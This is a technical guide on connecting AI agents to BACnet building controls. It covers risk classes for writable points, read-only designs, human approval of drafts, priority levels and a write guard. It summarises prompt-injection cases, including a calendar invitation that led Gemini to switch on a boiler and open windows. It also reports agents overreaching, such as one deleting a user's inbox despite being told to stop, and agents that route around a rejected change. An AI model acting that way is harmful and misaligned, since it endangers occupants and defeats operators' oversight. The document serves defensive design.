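The guideline's remedy is to apply "importance multipliers" to all requests (ASHRAE, 2024), so an engineer can make the server room's single request count as three. But the multiplier is an obscure number in a controller's settings, and an agent tidying up unusual values could easily reset it to one.

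Too few requests could also cause harm. ASHRAE notes in its 2024 addendum that the hot-water plant needs requests from hot-water valves before it can start. If an agent lowers the heating setpoints across the building on a winter night, the valves close, the requests stop and the plant can switch off. If the air handler's heating coil sends no requests, freezing outside air could then pass over it while no hot water flows through it.

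CISA and its co-authors tell owners to account for such cascading failures. These failures are hard to find from a list of points, because neither the point names nor the network map shows which value feeds which calculation. An engineer has to read the control sequences and trace each proposed writable point to everything it influences.

### Three classes

The answers lead to three classes, and the most serious answer decides.

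An agent should never write to a point if a bad value could injure someone or cause damage that staff cannot undo, or if harm would come before anyone could step in. It should also never write to safeguards or to anything staff need to recover control.

Fire and smoke control belongs here because people's escape depends on it. The *2021 Seattle Building Code* (City of Seattle, 2021) states that smoke control systems are meant to provide "a tenable environment for the evacuation or relocation of occupants". It also requires designers to consider how heating and ventilation equipment moves smoke. An agent should therefore not be able to directly command an ordinary supply fan that also serves smoke control. Firefighters need final control over such equipment, and *Fire-fighter's smoke control panel* (Code of Massachusetts Regulations) requires a panel from which they can override the automatic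 controls.

Fans in some tall buildings pressurise the stairwells to keep smoke out, and that pressure pushes against the exit doors. If the fans run too hard, some occupants will be unable to get into the stairwell. *Capabilities of Smoke Control* cites a limit of 133 newtons (30 pounds) on the force needed to open an exit door against both the pressure and the door closer. Engineered Systems' *The Pitfalls of Pressurization Smoke Control Systems* gives the corresponding maximum pressure as 0.35 inches of water, or about 87 pascals. On a door of 1.9 square metres, that is a total force of about 165 newtons. Someone pulling at the handle has to overcome a little over half of that force, plus the closer's resistance.

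Isolation-room pressure has a far smaller margin for error. CDC notes that new facilities are no longer allowed to include rooms that staff can switch between positive and negative pressure. It discourages using such rooms in older hospitals, partly because of the potential for error in switching.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) warns in *Heating and Cooling Coil Freeze Protection Design for 100% Outside Air AHUs* (2023) that an air handler's coils can freeze, burst and flood a building. A low-temperature switch, typically set at about 3 °C, shuts down the air handler and starts a pump to keep the water moving. A person then has to reset the switch by hand. An agent with permission to reset the switch or lower its setting could keep restarting a unit whose coils are about to burst. The risk is higher in NIH's laboratories, which use only outside air, than in an office that recirculates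 most of its air.

The last items in this class are controller programs, firmware (a device's built-in software) and user accounts, because whoever changes them can also remove the means of fixing everything else, as the German case illustrates. CISA and its co-authors recommend separating control systems from safety systems on the network. Where an owner has done this, the agent's gateway may have no network route to much of this class.

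The second class holds points that the agent may write only after a person approves each change. A bad value would affect many rooms or an expensive machine, but staff could reverse it in time. This class includes commands to start and stop chillers and boilers, and the central setpoints for air and water. Requiring approval does little to disrupt the building's operation, because trim-and-respond logic already adjusts many of the central setpoints automatically.

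In the third class, the agent may write within fixed bounds without asking. Limits on the value, rate and number of changes keep the effects minor, slow and easy to reverse, even if the agent changes every permitted point at once.

Neubauer and colleagues similarly count comfort setpoints as low risk, and equipment sequencing, emergency ventilation and emergency boiler shutdown as high risk. None of the 66 studies they reviewed gave a language model unsupervised control of anything high-risk. Their scheme sorts commands by type, but the example of the 388 setpoints shows that the number of changes matters too.

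### The example building, sorted

| Point or command | Worst physical result | Can staff undo it? | Time to harm | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor 6 zone setpoints (12) | Uncomfortable rooms on floors 5 and 6 | Yes | Usually hours | Within bounds |
| Floor 6 meeting-room light levels | A dim or glaring room | Yes, at once | Immediate but minor | Within bounds |
| All 400 zone setpoints together | Central plant starts, stops or drifts; warmer water to the server room | Yes, but slowly | Minutes to hours | Approval |
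| Supply-air temperature setpoint, floors 5 and 6 | Two floors too hot or too cold | Yes | Tens of minutes | Approval |
| Minimum position of the outside-air damper | Stale air, or a cold coil in frost | Usually | Minutes in hard frost | Approval |
| Chiller stop | Server shutdown | Yes, but a restart takes minutes | Minutes, while pumps and fans run | Approval |
| Server-room cooling fans | Server shutdown, possible damage | Not always | About a minute | Never |
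| Stairwell pressurisation fans | Smoke in the stairs, or doors too heavy to open | Not during a fire | Seconds | Never |
| Freeze switch: setting and reset | Burst coil and flood | No | Minutes in hard frost | Never |
| Outside-temperature reading | Frost routines fail to start | Not after a coil bursts | Minutes to hours | Never |
| Controller programs, firmware and accounts | Loss of control over the equipment | Sometimes not | Varies | Never |

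The outside-temperature reading is included because many controllers let a technician substitute a fixed value for a sensor during testing, and a program can often do the same over the network. If the substituted value is 15 °C on a night of hard frost, every routine that relies on it will run as it would in mild weather. An independent freeze switch would still work, because it measures the air at the coil.

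The server-room fans are in the strictest class because approval would not protect them well. The approver would have to spot a mistake before the command is sent, because there is almost no time to correct it afterward. If a chiller is stopped by mistake, an operator who stays to watch has a few minutes, which is enough to correct it.

The sorting is valid only for the building as it was when the points were sorted. If a tenant turns a floor 6 meeting room into a computer room, its zone setpoint now belongs in the fast case instead of the slow one, but the point's name and place on the list stay the same. Whenever a room's use changes, the owner should sort its points again before the agent next writes to them.

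## Read-only access and drafted changes

Once the points are sorted, a cautious owner will at first let the agent only read points and draft changes. How safe this is depends on what happens if the agent tries to write anyway and how often reviewers notice a bad draft.

### Four ways to make access read-only

Access is read-only if any write the agent sends fails. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never change a setpoint", doesn't make access read-only, because the agent can still write. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. An instruction is still worth including because it should reduce mistaken attempts to write, but something else has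 to block the rest.

A read-only account is stronger. The supervisory server checks logins, so the owner can create an account there that can view points but not change them. However, this restricts only access through the server. If the agent's computer can also reach the controllers directly, it can send them BACnet writes, and an ordinary controller has no accounts to check. Some servers also have separate permissions for editing a schedule or acknowledging an alarm, so an account shown as "read-only" on the main screen may still be able to do these things.

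A gateway that passes only read requests works even with controllers that don't check requests themselves. It should hold a list of the requests it allows and refuse all others, because a list of blocked requests can miss some. For example, the controller that Verush examined supported one request for writing a single property and another for writing several at once, besides the restart and clock requests. A gateway that blocked only the single write would let the others through. The gateway also has to be the only route to the controllers, and anyone who can edit its settings can turn writing back on.

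In the last arrangement, the control network pushes out a copy of its data for the agent to query. According to the UK NCSC, the simplest version uses a one-way protocol and network rules, and high-risk sites can add hardware. A wrong setting could reopen a path through the network rules, but it cannot reverse a data diode because the hardware itself only lets data flow one way.

A data diode guarantees only that data travel in one direction. It does not check whether the data are accurate or harmless. The UK NCSC warns against installing two diodes, one in each direction, with software coordinating the traffic between them. If a vendor offers a "diode-protected" agent that can also send commands, the owner should ask how those commands reach the control system.

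| Arrangement | The agent sends a write by mistake or after prompt injection | An attacker takes over the agent's computer | Can a wrong setting restore writing? | Live readings on request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Often goes through | Goes through | Writing was never blocked | Yes |
| Read-only account | Server refuses it | Blocked only if no other route reaches the controllers | Yes | Yes |
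| Gateway that passes only reads | Gateway refuses it | Blocked unless the attacker gets past or into the gateway | Yes | Yes |
| Copy pushed out by software | Has no route | Blocked unless the attacker gets through the network rules | Yes | No |
| Copy pushed out through a diode | Has no route | Has no route | No | No |

The pushed copy is the best default for an agent that only reads and drafts. Network rules are probably enough to protect it in an ordinary office, but there is a good case for the diode in a hospital or data centre. A gateway makes more sense if the agent needs live readings or the owner expects to let it write later.

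Whichever arrangement the owner chooses, an engineer should test it by sending a write command to a spare controller from the agent's own computer, using the agent's login. Asking the agent to send the command is a poor substitute, because a refusal shows only that the model declined on that occasion.

### What reading can still do

Reading can slow down a control network. Many room controllers share a serial cable, on which dozens of devices take turns sending data, often at 38,400 bits per second, thousands of times slower than an office network. Suppose that one floor of the example building has 40 zone controllers on such a cable, each with ten useful points, and that each request and reply takes 50 milliseconds, including the wait for a turn. The cable then carries 20 reads a second, so reading all 400 points takes 20 seconds. An agent that tried to read every point every ten seconds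 would need twice the cable's capacity, and the supervisory server's requests would queue behind the agent's.

A hypothetical example in the December guide from CISA and its partners limits data collection for an AI system to 80% of the network's bandwidth. The limit should be much lower on a shared controller cable, because 80% would leave only a fifth for running the building. It also helps to have one program collect each value at a fixed interval and store it, so that the agent can check the same room fifty times without sending anything to the controllers.

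Readings also show where people are. Each of the two rooms on Verush's test rack had a presence detector, but carbon dioxide levels and lighting reveal much the same thing without one. A burglar could learn from a few weeks of an office floor's data when the last person usually leaves. CISA and its partners warn that measurements can expose an organisation's patterns of activity, and that a model trained on the measurements may preserve them for longer.

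Configuration data stay useful to an attacker for years. CISA and its partners include network diagrams, equipment inventories and descriptions of control sequences in this category. Anyone who can read the points can get some of these data. Verush learned the controller's maker and model through read requests, and worked out which command controlled which room's lights.

The agent needs a list of points it may read as well as one of points it may write. For many tasks it needs only a count of occupied rooms per floor, not which rooms they are. The owner's contract with the supplier should also state whether the supplier may keep the readings or train on them. If tenants can question the agent, it should not tell one tenant whether another's boardroom is empty.

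### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An agent with no write access is still vulnerable to prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that an attacker can place text where the agent will read it, such as in a document, an email or a database record, without talking to the agent. The survey cites benchmarks in which these attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against the leading models of their day.

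A building has many such places, including work orders written by tenants and alarm messages typed by contractors. On a network without authentication, anyone who can reach a controller may also be able to edit point names and descriptions. An agent that cools meeting rooms before they fill up has to read the booking calendar, to which outsiders can often send invitations. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes attacks in which a robot's camera picks up instructions from a printed notice or a label on an appliance, while the robot's assigned task stays the same. The researchers tested this by adding the text directly to the robot's list of observations, without having the robot read it from an image. A building agent that examines photographs of equipment labels could face the same problem.

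In the best-known demonstration with physical effects, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025, *Invitation Is All You Need!*) tested Google's Gemini assistant on their own accounts. They sent a calendar invitation with instructions to the model in its title. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events, and carried out the instructions after the user's next ordinary reply. In separate runs, it switched on a boiler, opened the windows and turned on the lights in a real apartment.

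These were three of 14 scenarios, and others included deleting appointments and leaking emails. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk, but they used their own scoring scheme, so the demonstrations are stronger evidence.

Google had already partly separated reading from acting. One component of the assistant handled the calendar and another handled home devices, and neither could start the other. But a central model could start either, and it acted on the invitation's text when the calendar component passed it on. An owner therefore has to judge an agent by all its tools together. An agent with a read-only connection to the control network and permission to send email could still get a boiler shut down by emailing the maintenance contractor.

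The researchers told Google on 22 February 2025. That June, Google said it had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers to detect prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* describes how, despite these changes, researchers at SafeBreach, a security company that took part in the calendar work, later gained control of smart-home devices through message notifications. They reported this in August 2025, and Google fixed it in mid-November. Today's models are much newer than those in the calendar study, so these attacks may well fail now, but the second discovery suggests that an owner should not rely on filters alone.

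For readings, an owner can remove most of the risk by having the gateway pass on only numbers and fixed states, and take every point name from a list that an engineer wrote. This keeps instructions out of the readings, although the values may still be false. Work orders are harder to secure because the agent needs to read their free text. If an agent without write access reads a malicious work order, it may produce a draft that serves the attacker, and the person who reviews the draft is the last safeguard.

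### What a draft should contain

A draft should list the point, its current and proposed values, the reason for the change, the expected effect and how to reverse it. Suppose the calendar shows 180 people arriving on floor 6 of the example building at 14:00. The normal control logic will respond only after the rooms have warmed up, so the agent drafts an early change to the air handler.

| Part of the draft | Entry | Where it comes from |
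|---|---|---|
| Point | Supply-air temperature setpoint, floors 5 and 6 | The engineer's point list |
| Current value | 16 °C, read at 12:58 | The plant, through the gateway |
| Proposed value | 14 °C until 15:00 | The agent |
| Reason | 180 people booked on floor 6 at 14:00 | The agent, with the booking attached |
| Expected effect | Floor 6 about 1 °C cooler by 14:00; colder air on floor 5 too | The agent, beside current room temperatures from the plant |
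| Way back | Release the override | The engineer's point list |

The rollback step should release the override so that the automatic logic can resume at whatever value the building then needs. An instruction such as "return the setpoint to 16 °C" would only replace one override with another.

The last column matters because an agent's account of the plant can be wrong. The model may have misread a value, made one up or followed a planted instruction, and its explanation will probably sound just as reasonable as a correct one. An approver who sees only the agent's summary can check only whether it is consistent. The current value and the room temperatures should therefore reach the approver's screen without passing through the model. CISA and its partners also recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. For example, if the agent reports that floor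 6 is stifling, someone can go there to check.

Even accurate values may not be enough if the approver sees each change on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule. The 388 office setpoints raised on a hot afternoon pose the same problem, because each draft would propose a harmless one-degree change. The screen therefore also has to show how many similar changes the agent has already made or proposed, and what they add up to.

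An approved draft should go through the same change process as work by staff and contractors. The UK NCSC describes this process in OT as involving detailed planning, change logs and advance notice. For a two-degree change lasting two hours, the planning can be brief. The duty engineer reads the draft, approves or rejects it and, if approved, enters the change at the supervisory server. The log records the decision and the values the engineer saw. The approval should cover only that exact change and lapse if the draft or the plant changes before anyone applies it.

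Rejected drafts belong in the log too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another way after someone refuses a request. If the engineer rejects colder supply air, the agent may draft lower setpoints for all 12 zones on floor 6. The zones would then send enough cooling requests to lower the supply air temperature anyway. The engineer who receives those drafts needs to know about the first refusal.

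### How often people catch a bad request

No study has measured how well building operators review an agent's drafts. The closest evidence, from office and household tasks, is discouraging.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to act as reviewers, in groups of 20 that each saw a different screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's stated rule.

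| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

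Reviewers approved more than half of the unsafe requests when they saw the kind of prompt that many products use. Better information cut that share by more than half. Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the facts. The further gain from organising the facts is less certain, because the range of plausible differences includes zero after statistical adjustment. Organising them also made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either of the two fuller screens.

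Hossain and colleagues took the evidence on the most detailed screen from a recorder that logged the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account. They warn that reviewers could trust a confident but wrong summary too much, and they have not tested whether people would notice that a summary was wrong.

An agent that drafts a change every fifteen minutes would produce 96 drafts a day, which would take about 53 minutes to review at 33 seconds each. If one draft in a hundred were bad and reviewers did as well as the best group, they would approve a bad draft roughly every four days and reject about 13 good ones every day.

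A trained operator who knows the plant might do better than the study's volunteers, who were recruited on social media. But half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and an operator who has just approved three hundred good drafts in a row has much less reason to look closely at the next one. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

*Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of people who use agents at work, supports that concern. Practitioners described giving up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, and the study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit more than growing trust. An owner should therefore be wary of a vendor's claim that customers approve 98% of its agent's suggestions, since that could mean either that the suggestions are excellent or that customers have stopped reading them.

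*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the user could not tell from the prompt what the command would do. The building equivalent would be asking an operator to approve "write 14.0 to analog value 2207".

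Engineers may also rely too much on the agent to report problems outside its drafts. CISA and its partners warn that operators may miss important safety information if the AI misses it first. For example, an engineer who spends the morning approving comfort changes may assume the agent would have mentioned a failing pump.

### Whether fewer approvals would work better

Many designers conclude that people should receive fewer, more carefully chosen requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes that software sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, then block the most dangerous, allow low-risk ones automatically and send only the rest to a person. The three classes of points in the example building work the same way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another option, in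 which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. An operator could approve one plan for the conference, covering the air handler and all 12 zones, and would see the combined effect in one place.

These proposals would save time, but the most direct test suggests that they may not improve each decision. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. For another group, an AI model screened the actions first, handling eight harmless ones itself and passing on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. Although this screening was close to ideal, this group blocked only 53.9% of the overreach.

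The last group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They did worst, blocking about 40% of overreach actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

This evidence is limited, partly because the sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short to produce the fatigue that fewer requests are supposed to prevent. Not every approval was a mistake, either. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the user had not requested but might have welcomed. Still, building agents will also propose plausible extras, such as a small, unrequested energy saving, and an operator may well approve them for the same reason.

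The two experiments suggest that an owner gains more from improving what the approver sees than from only cutting the number of requests. Fixed checks seem to help more than either. Hossain and colleagues also ran their monitor as an automatic gate, which blocked any action that broke the user's rule or that it lacked the evidence to judge. With one small language model as the agent, the gate cut the number of unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, with no human involved. The agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 100 of 120 instead of 104.

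But the gate depended on good records. When the researchers removed part of the log, the monitor detected only 64% of violations that build up over several steps, down from 86%, and the agent completed only 77% of legitimate tasks. An owner who wants this kind of check must therefore first record the agent's requests.

Screening an agent's actions according to their risk is easier in building control than in office work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found no production system that does this, even though it is the only approach the paper reviewed that is claimed to offer both high security and little fatigue. Much of the difficulty is that a general office agent can issue an endless variety of commands. A building has a finite list of points, which an engineer can sort by risk before the agent starts. The software can then use that list to select drafts for a person to review, without assessing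 the risk itself.

### When a draft becomes a write

Approval is tedious, so vendors offer ways to avoid it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review by Michael and Roesner, found that commercial agents rely heavily on asking the user, and that often the only alternative is to let another AI model decide. If a second model approves an agent's drafted changes to a building's controls and a program applies them, the two models together have write access. The second model may catch some errors, but it may also have read the same malicious work order that misled the agent.

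An "always allow" button has a similar effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* points out that it quietly widens what the user trusts. An operator who clicks it on a one-degree change to a meeting room may have authorised every later change to that room, or to every room, depending on how the vendor implemented it. The interface still labels the agent's changes as drafts, but they take effect without anyone reading them.

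A countdown with a cancel button is also weaker than it looks. Nassi and colleagues recommend it only as a last resort and exclude it from their estimate of how much safeguards reduce risk, because it relies on the user to stop the attack.

An owner can check whether a product only drafts changes by asking the vendor to show what happens to a proposed change when no one acts on it. If the change still reaches the equipment, the agent has authority to write or schedule commands, and its drafts need the same limits as any other command. The owner should also check who can mark a draft as approved. If the agent can edit the database field that records approval, it can approve its own work.

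## Write access and scheduled changes

A BACnet point can hold up to sixteen competing commands, each at a different priority. An agent's command may therefore do nothing when the agent sends it, then take effect days later when the higher-priority commands are cleared, by which time operators may have forgotten it.

### How a BACnet write works

Suppose the gateway has to change the cooling setpoint of one zone on floor 6 to 21.0 °C. Its "write property" request can carry a priority from 1 (highest) to 16 (lowest) along with the new value.

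The controller first checks whether it can carry out the request. ASHRAE (2024), an addendum to the BACnet standard, lists the errors a controller can return, such as "write access denied" or "value out of range". The range is whatever the device can accept, which may be much wider than the owner would want. For example, the sample point list in *BACnet Driver*, from the documentation for the open-source control platform VOLTTRON, gives a supply fan's speed command a range of 0 to 100%. A controller with that range would accept 0 and stop the fan.

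For each point that accepts prioritised commands, the controller keeps a priority array of sixteen slots, one for each priority level. The controller puts a new value in the slot for the request's level, or in slot 16 if the request has no priority. Empty slots hold Null. The controller continuously looks for the highest-priority slot that is not Null and gives the point that slot's value, according to the rule quoted in an official interpretation (ASHRAE, 2025).

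To release a command, a program writes Null to the point at the level it used for the command. The highest remaining command then takes effect. If all sixteen slots are empty, the point uses its "relinquish default", a fallback value stored in the controller.

BACnet gives some of the levels names, which Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* lists:

| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety |
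| 2 | Automatic life safety |
| 5 | Critical equipment control, such as defrosting |
| 6 | Minimum on/off time, which keeps equipment from switching too often |
| 8 | Manual operator |
| 3, 4, 7 and 9 to 16 | Available for the site to assign |

The sender of a write command chooses its priority level, so an agent could write at level 1, which is meant for manual life-safety commands. To prevent this, the gateway should set the priority level and ignore any level in the model's request.

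A program can also write to several points in one request. The controller makes the changes in order and stops at the first one that fails, but the earlier changes remain. If the write to the seventh of 12 zones on floor 6 fails, the first six zones have the new setpoint and the other six have the old one. The gateway then has to either change the remaining six or release the first six.

A power failure can also change which commands are active. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains that a restart empties every slot, but Johnson Controls' *Analog Output Attributes* describes a setting that restores selected commands afterwards. An agent's command might disappear or come back, so the gateway should read its points again after any restart.

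### Why an agent should write below the operator

An agent should write at a level numbered higher than 8, which has lower priority, so that staff can always overrule it from their usual screens. If it wrote at level 5, an operator who tried to correct a cold room at level 8 would see no change.

An agent that shares level 8 with the operators could accidentally release an operator's override when it releases its own command at the end of a task. Chipkin's *BACnet*, a support article, explains that when two devices write at the same level, the later command replaces the earlier one, and a release from either device clears the slot.

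Software can end up sharing level 8 with human operators without the owner choosing it. OPC Foundation's *B.5 Write with priority* recommends level 8 as the default for software that translates writes from OPC UA, another industrial data standard, into BACnet. Schneider Electric's building software uses level 16 for ordinary writes but level 8 when a user forces a value. VOLTTRON lets an engineer set the highest level that programs may use. The default limit is 8, which still lets programs write at the operators' level, although the example in its documentation uses 10.

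Level 16 is also a poor choice, because every write without a stated priority goes there. If a schedule and an agent both used it, the agent's release would clear the schedule's command too, and the point would fall back to its default until the schedule next wrote a value.

The best choice is a level from 9 to 15 that no other program uses; the examples here use 12. An engineer should check what else writes to the same points, since an existing energy-saving program at level 10 would always override the agent's writes at 12. Some old equipment may not accept low-priority writes at all. In *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software*, Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues report on conventional analytics software that writes to control systems in 44 buildings. One old controller would not accept the software's commands. They suspect that someone had disabled lower-priority writes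 to protect a memory chip that wears out after a limited number of changes.

A low priority level matters only when commands to the same point conflict. If nobody else has commanded a point, a bad value written at level 12 controls the equipment just as fully as one written at level 1. The owner still has to decide which class each point belongs to.

### A forgotten override

Suppose the agent cools a zone on floor 6 before a Friday afternoon conference, but its software crashes before it can release the command.

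| Time | Event | Level 8 | Level 12 | Level 16 | Setpoint in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | The schedule sets the daytime value | Null | Null | 23.0 °C | 23.0 °C |
| 13:00 | The agent commands 21.0 °C | Null | 21.0 °C | 23.0 °C | 21.0 °C |
| 13:40 | Guests complain of the cold, so an operator sets 22.5 °C | 22.5 °C | 21.0 °C | 23.0 °C | 22.5 °C |
| 17:30 | The operator releases the override before going home | Null | 21.0 °C | 23.0 °C | 21.0 °C |
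| 19:00 | The schedule sets the weekend value | Null | 21.0 °C | 28.0 °C | 21.0 °C |

The operator acted correctly at 17:30 and would have expected the zone to return to 23.0 °C, but the forgotten 21.0 °C setpoint took effect again. The schedule cannot override it, so the zone will keep calling for cooling in an empty building all weekend and will still be too cold on Monday.

An engineer who investigates on Monday could easily blame the operator. BACnet has a "last command time" property, but ASHRAE (2020) specifies that when a release changes a point's value, this property shows the time of the release, which here would be 17:30 on Friday. A separate list records the time of the last command at each level, and its entry for level 12 would show 13:00. The engineer needs that list or the priority array to find the cause, but some tools cannot display either one. VOLTTRON's driver, for example,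 cannot read array properties.

People also forget to release overrides. In *From fault-detection to automated fault correction*, Pritoni, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested software for correcting faults, including "override not released". Granderson and colleagues describe a case in which somebody overrode a chilled-water valve to a partly open position shortly after 2 p.m., although the air was already too warm with the valve fully open. The software diagnosed the problem by about 9 a.m. the next day, and an operator authorised the override's release.

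Granderson and colleagues recommend that staff have the final say on releasing old manual overrides. This makes sense because an override may be there for a good reason, such as a broken part. Releasing an agent's overrides requires less caution, since none should outlast the agent's task. The gateway can release them itself when the task ends, whether or not the agent is still running.

The gateway should also release the agent's command as soon as a higher-priority command appears on the same point. In the example, it would have cleared level 12 at 13:40. Nobody in the room would have noticed, because 22.5 °C was already in force. When the operator released their command, the zone would have returned to 23.0 °C.

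The gateway can fail too. For software that continuously adjusts setpoints, Granderson and colleagues recommend a heartbeat, a signal that the software sends at every update, typically every five minutes. If the signal stops, the building's own control sequences take over again. An engineer has to program this response into the control system before the agent starts. The gateway should send the heartbeat, which shows only that the gateway is running and doesn't show whether the agent's commands are sensible.

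Releasing many points at once can cause a surge in electricity demand. In one of the field tests, software raised a building's average cooling setpoint from about 21.5 °C to nearly 24 °C over 45 minutes to reduce demand, then later lowered the setpoints gradually to avoid a spike. A gateway that holds dozens of zones should likewise stagger their release.

### Points without a priority array

Some points have no priority array. According to ASHRAE, "value objects", which hold a number in the controller instead of directly driving an output, vary in whether they have one. Zone setpoints are often value objects, so an agent may well encounter points without a priority array. When a program writes to such a point, the new value replaces the old one, as Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* explains. The controller ignores any priority in the request, so an agent writing at level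 12 can overwrite an operator's value.

Releasing such a point does not work either, because the standard requires the controller to leave the value unchanged but report that the write succeeded. ASHRAE introduced this rule so that software could send a release to any of these points without handling errors. A gateway can therefore record a successful release while the point stays at the agent's 21.0 °C.

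The gateway should therefore try to read each point's priority array in advance. An "unknown property" error means the point doesn't have one. Before writing to such a point, the gateway has to read the old value and save it somewhere that survives a restart.

Restoring the old value when a task ends can also go wrong. Suppose an agent changes a setpoint from 23.0 °C to 21.0 °C, and an operator then changes it to 22.5 °C. If the gateway restores 23.0 °C, it erases the operator's choice. It should restore the old value only if the point still holds the agent's 21.0 °C. Even then, the saved value may be out of date, for instance if the building has since switched to its night settings, so an engineer may prefer to have the gateway look up the value the schedule currently requires.

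### Scheduled changes

Conditions can change after an engineer approves a scheduled change but before it starts. For example, an engineer might approve on Thursday a request to cool floor 6 for 180 guests from 12:30 on Friday. Before the cooling starts, the organiser might cancel the event, a fan might fail, or an operator might take control of the zones.

The safety of a scheduled change depends partly on which device stores it. In BACnet, a device can store scheduled changes in a Schedule object. Chipkin's *What the Schedule Object Is* says the object contains a weekly timetable, exceptions for particular dates, a list of points to write to and a priority for writing. At the set time, the controller writes the value itself, without sending the command through the gateway or checking whether the change is still needed, for example if a conference has been cancelled. Chipkin's *BACnet Schedule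 and Calendar Objects* adds that a schedule depends on the device's clock, and also on the network if it controls points in other devices.

Permission to edit a Schedule object can also give an agent more power than the owner intended. ASHRAE's addendum requires devices that support a standard set of scheduling functions to let users change the priority of any schedule that can write to prioritised points. An engineer can use this to set a schedule's priority to level 12, but an agent with access to the same property could give the schedule a higher priority than level 8.

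It is safer to keep the agent's scheduled changes in the gateway and not let the agent write to Schedule objects at all. The gateway then treats each change as a new write when its time comes. For the conference, it might store this:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 12 zone setpoints on floor 6 to 22.0 °C | States exactly what the engineer approved |
| Start | Friday 12:30, local time | Cools the rooms before the guests arrive |
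| Latest start | Friday 13:30 | Prevents a late start if the gateway has been offline |
| Conditions | Booking still exists; setpoints still at 23.0 °C; no operator override | Stops the change if circumstances are different |
| End | Release all 12 zones from 16:00 | Prevents forgotten overrides |
| Owner | The duty engineer, by name | Gives the gateway somebody to notify |

At 12:30 the gateway tests the conditions and runs the same checks as for an immediate write. If anything fails, it leaves the setpoints alone and notifies the owner. The conditions should be able to stop a change but not start or enlarge one. A false calendar entry can then do no worse than leave the rooms at their normal temperature or cool them for a meeting that is no longer happening.

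The latest start time matters because some scheduling software runs missed jobs when it restarts. Without it, a gateway that came back online at 15:20 would start cooling the rooms when the conference was nearly over.

The owner must be a person who can decide what to do when a check fails. If that person leaves the company, the gateway should suspend the change until someone else takes ownership of it. Recurring changes also need an end date, after which the owner must approve them again. A Schedule object can have a date range, but an engineer should test whether the controller releases the last value when the range ends.

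VOLTTRON's *Actuator Agent* describes a scheduler that interprets a time without a time zone as local time, which could cause an agent running on a cloud server to act at the wrong hour. The scheduler also rejects a task that overlaps with another on the same device, unless the new task has a high enough priority to displace the old one. Without such a rule, two changes approved days apart could conflict.

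A person should approve automatic corrections to schedules unless the software has a reliable list of exceptions to the usual hours. In one of Granderson and colleagues' field tests, software compared a rooftop unit's running hours with a reference schedule. When the difference over two days exceeded five hours, the software rewrote the schedule for every day of the week. This fixed the deliberate errors in the test, but the same rule could erase longer opening hours that somebody had set for a special event.

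### The guard as an algorithm

Immediate and scheduled writes both pass through the guard, the fixed code in the gateway that checks each command. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, put such a guard between AI agents and a real air-conditioning plant. The version below keeps the order of their checks but uses invented limits for a floor 6 zone with a normal setpoint of 23.0 °C.

For each request to change a point:

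1. Refuse it if the point is not on the list for the current task.
2. Refuse it if the new value is outside the permitted range, here 21 to 25 °C.
3. Refuse it if a person has changed the point in the past hour, or if a command at levels 1 to 8 is active.
4. Refuse it if the new value differs from the current one by more than 1.0 °C.
5. Refuse it if the agent's changes to the point, including this one, would add up to more than 2.0 °C in an hour or 3.0 °C over the task.
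6. Refuse it if less than ten minutes have passed since the agent's last change to the point.
7. Write the value at level 12.
8. Read back the point's value and its level 12 slot after a few seconds, and again after two minutes.
9. Record the request and its result, including the reason for any refusal.

An afternoon's requests might go like this:

| Time | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | 20.0 °C | Refused: outside the range |
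| 13:01 | 21.0 °C | Refused: a step of 2.0 °C |
| 13:02 | 22.0 °C | Accepted |
| 13:05 | 21.0 °C | Refused: only three minutes since the last change |
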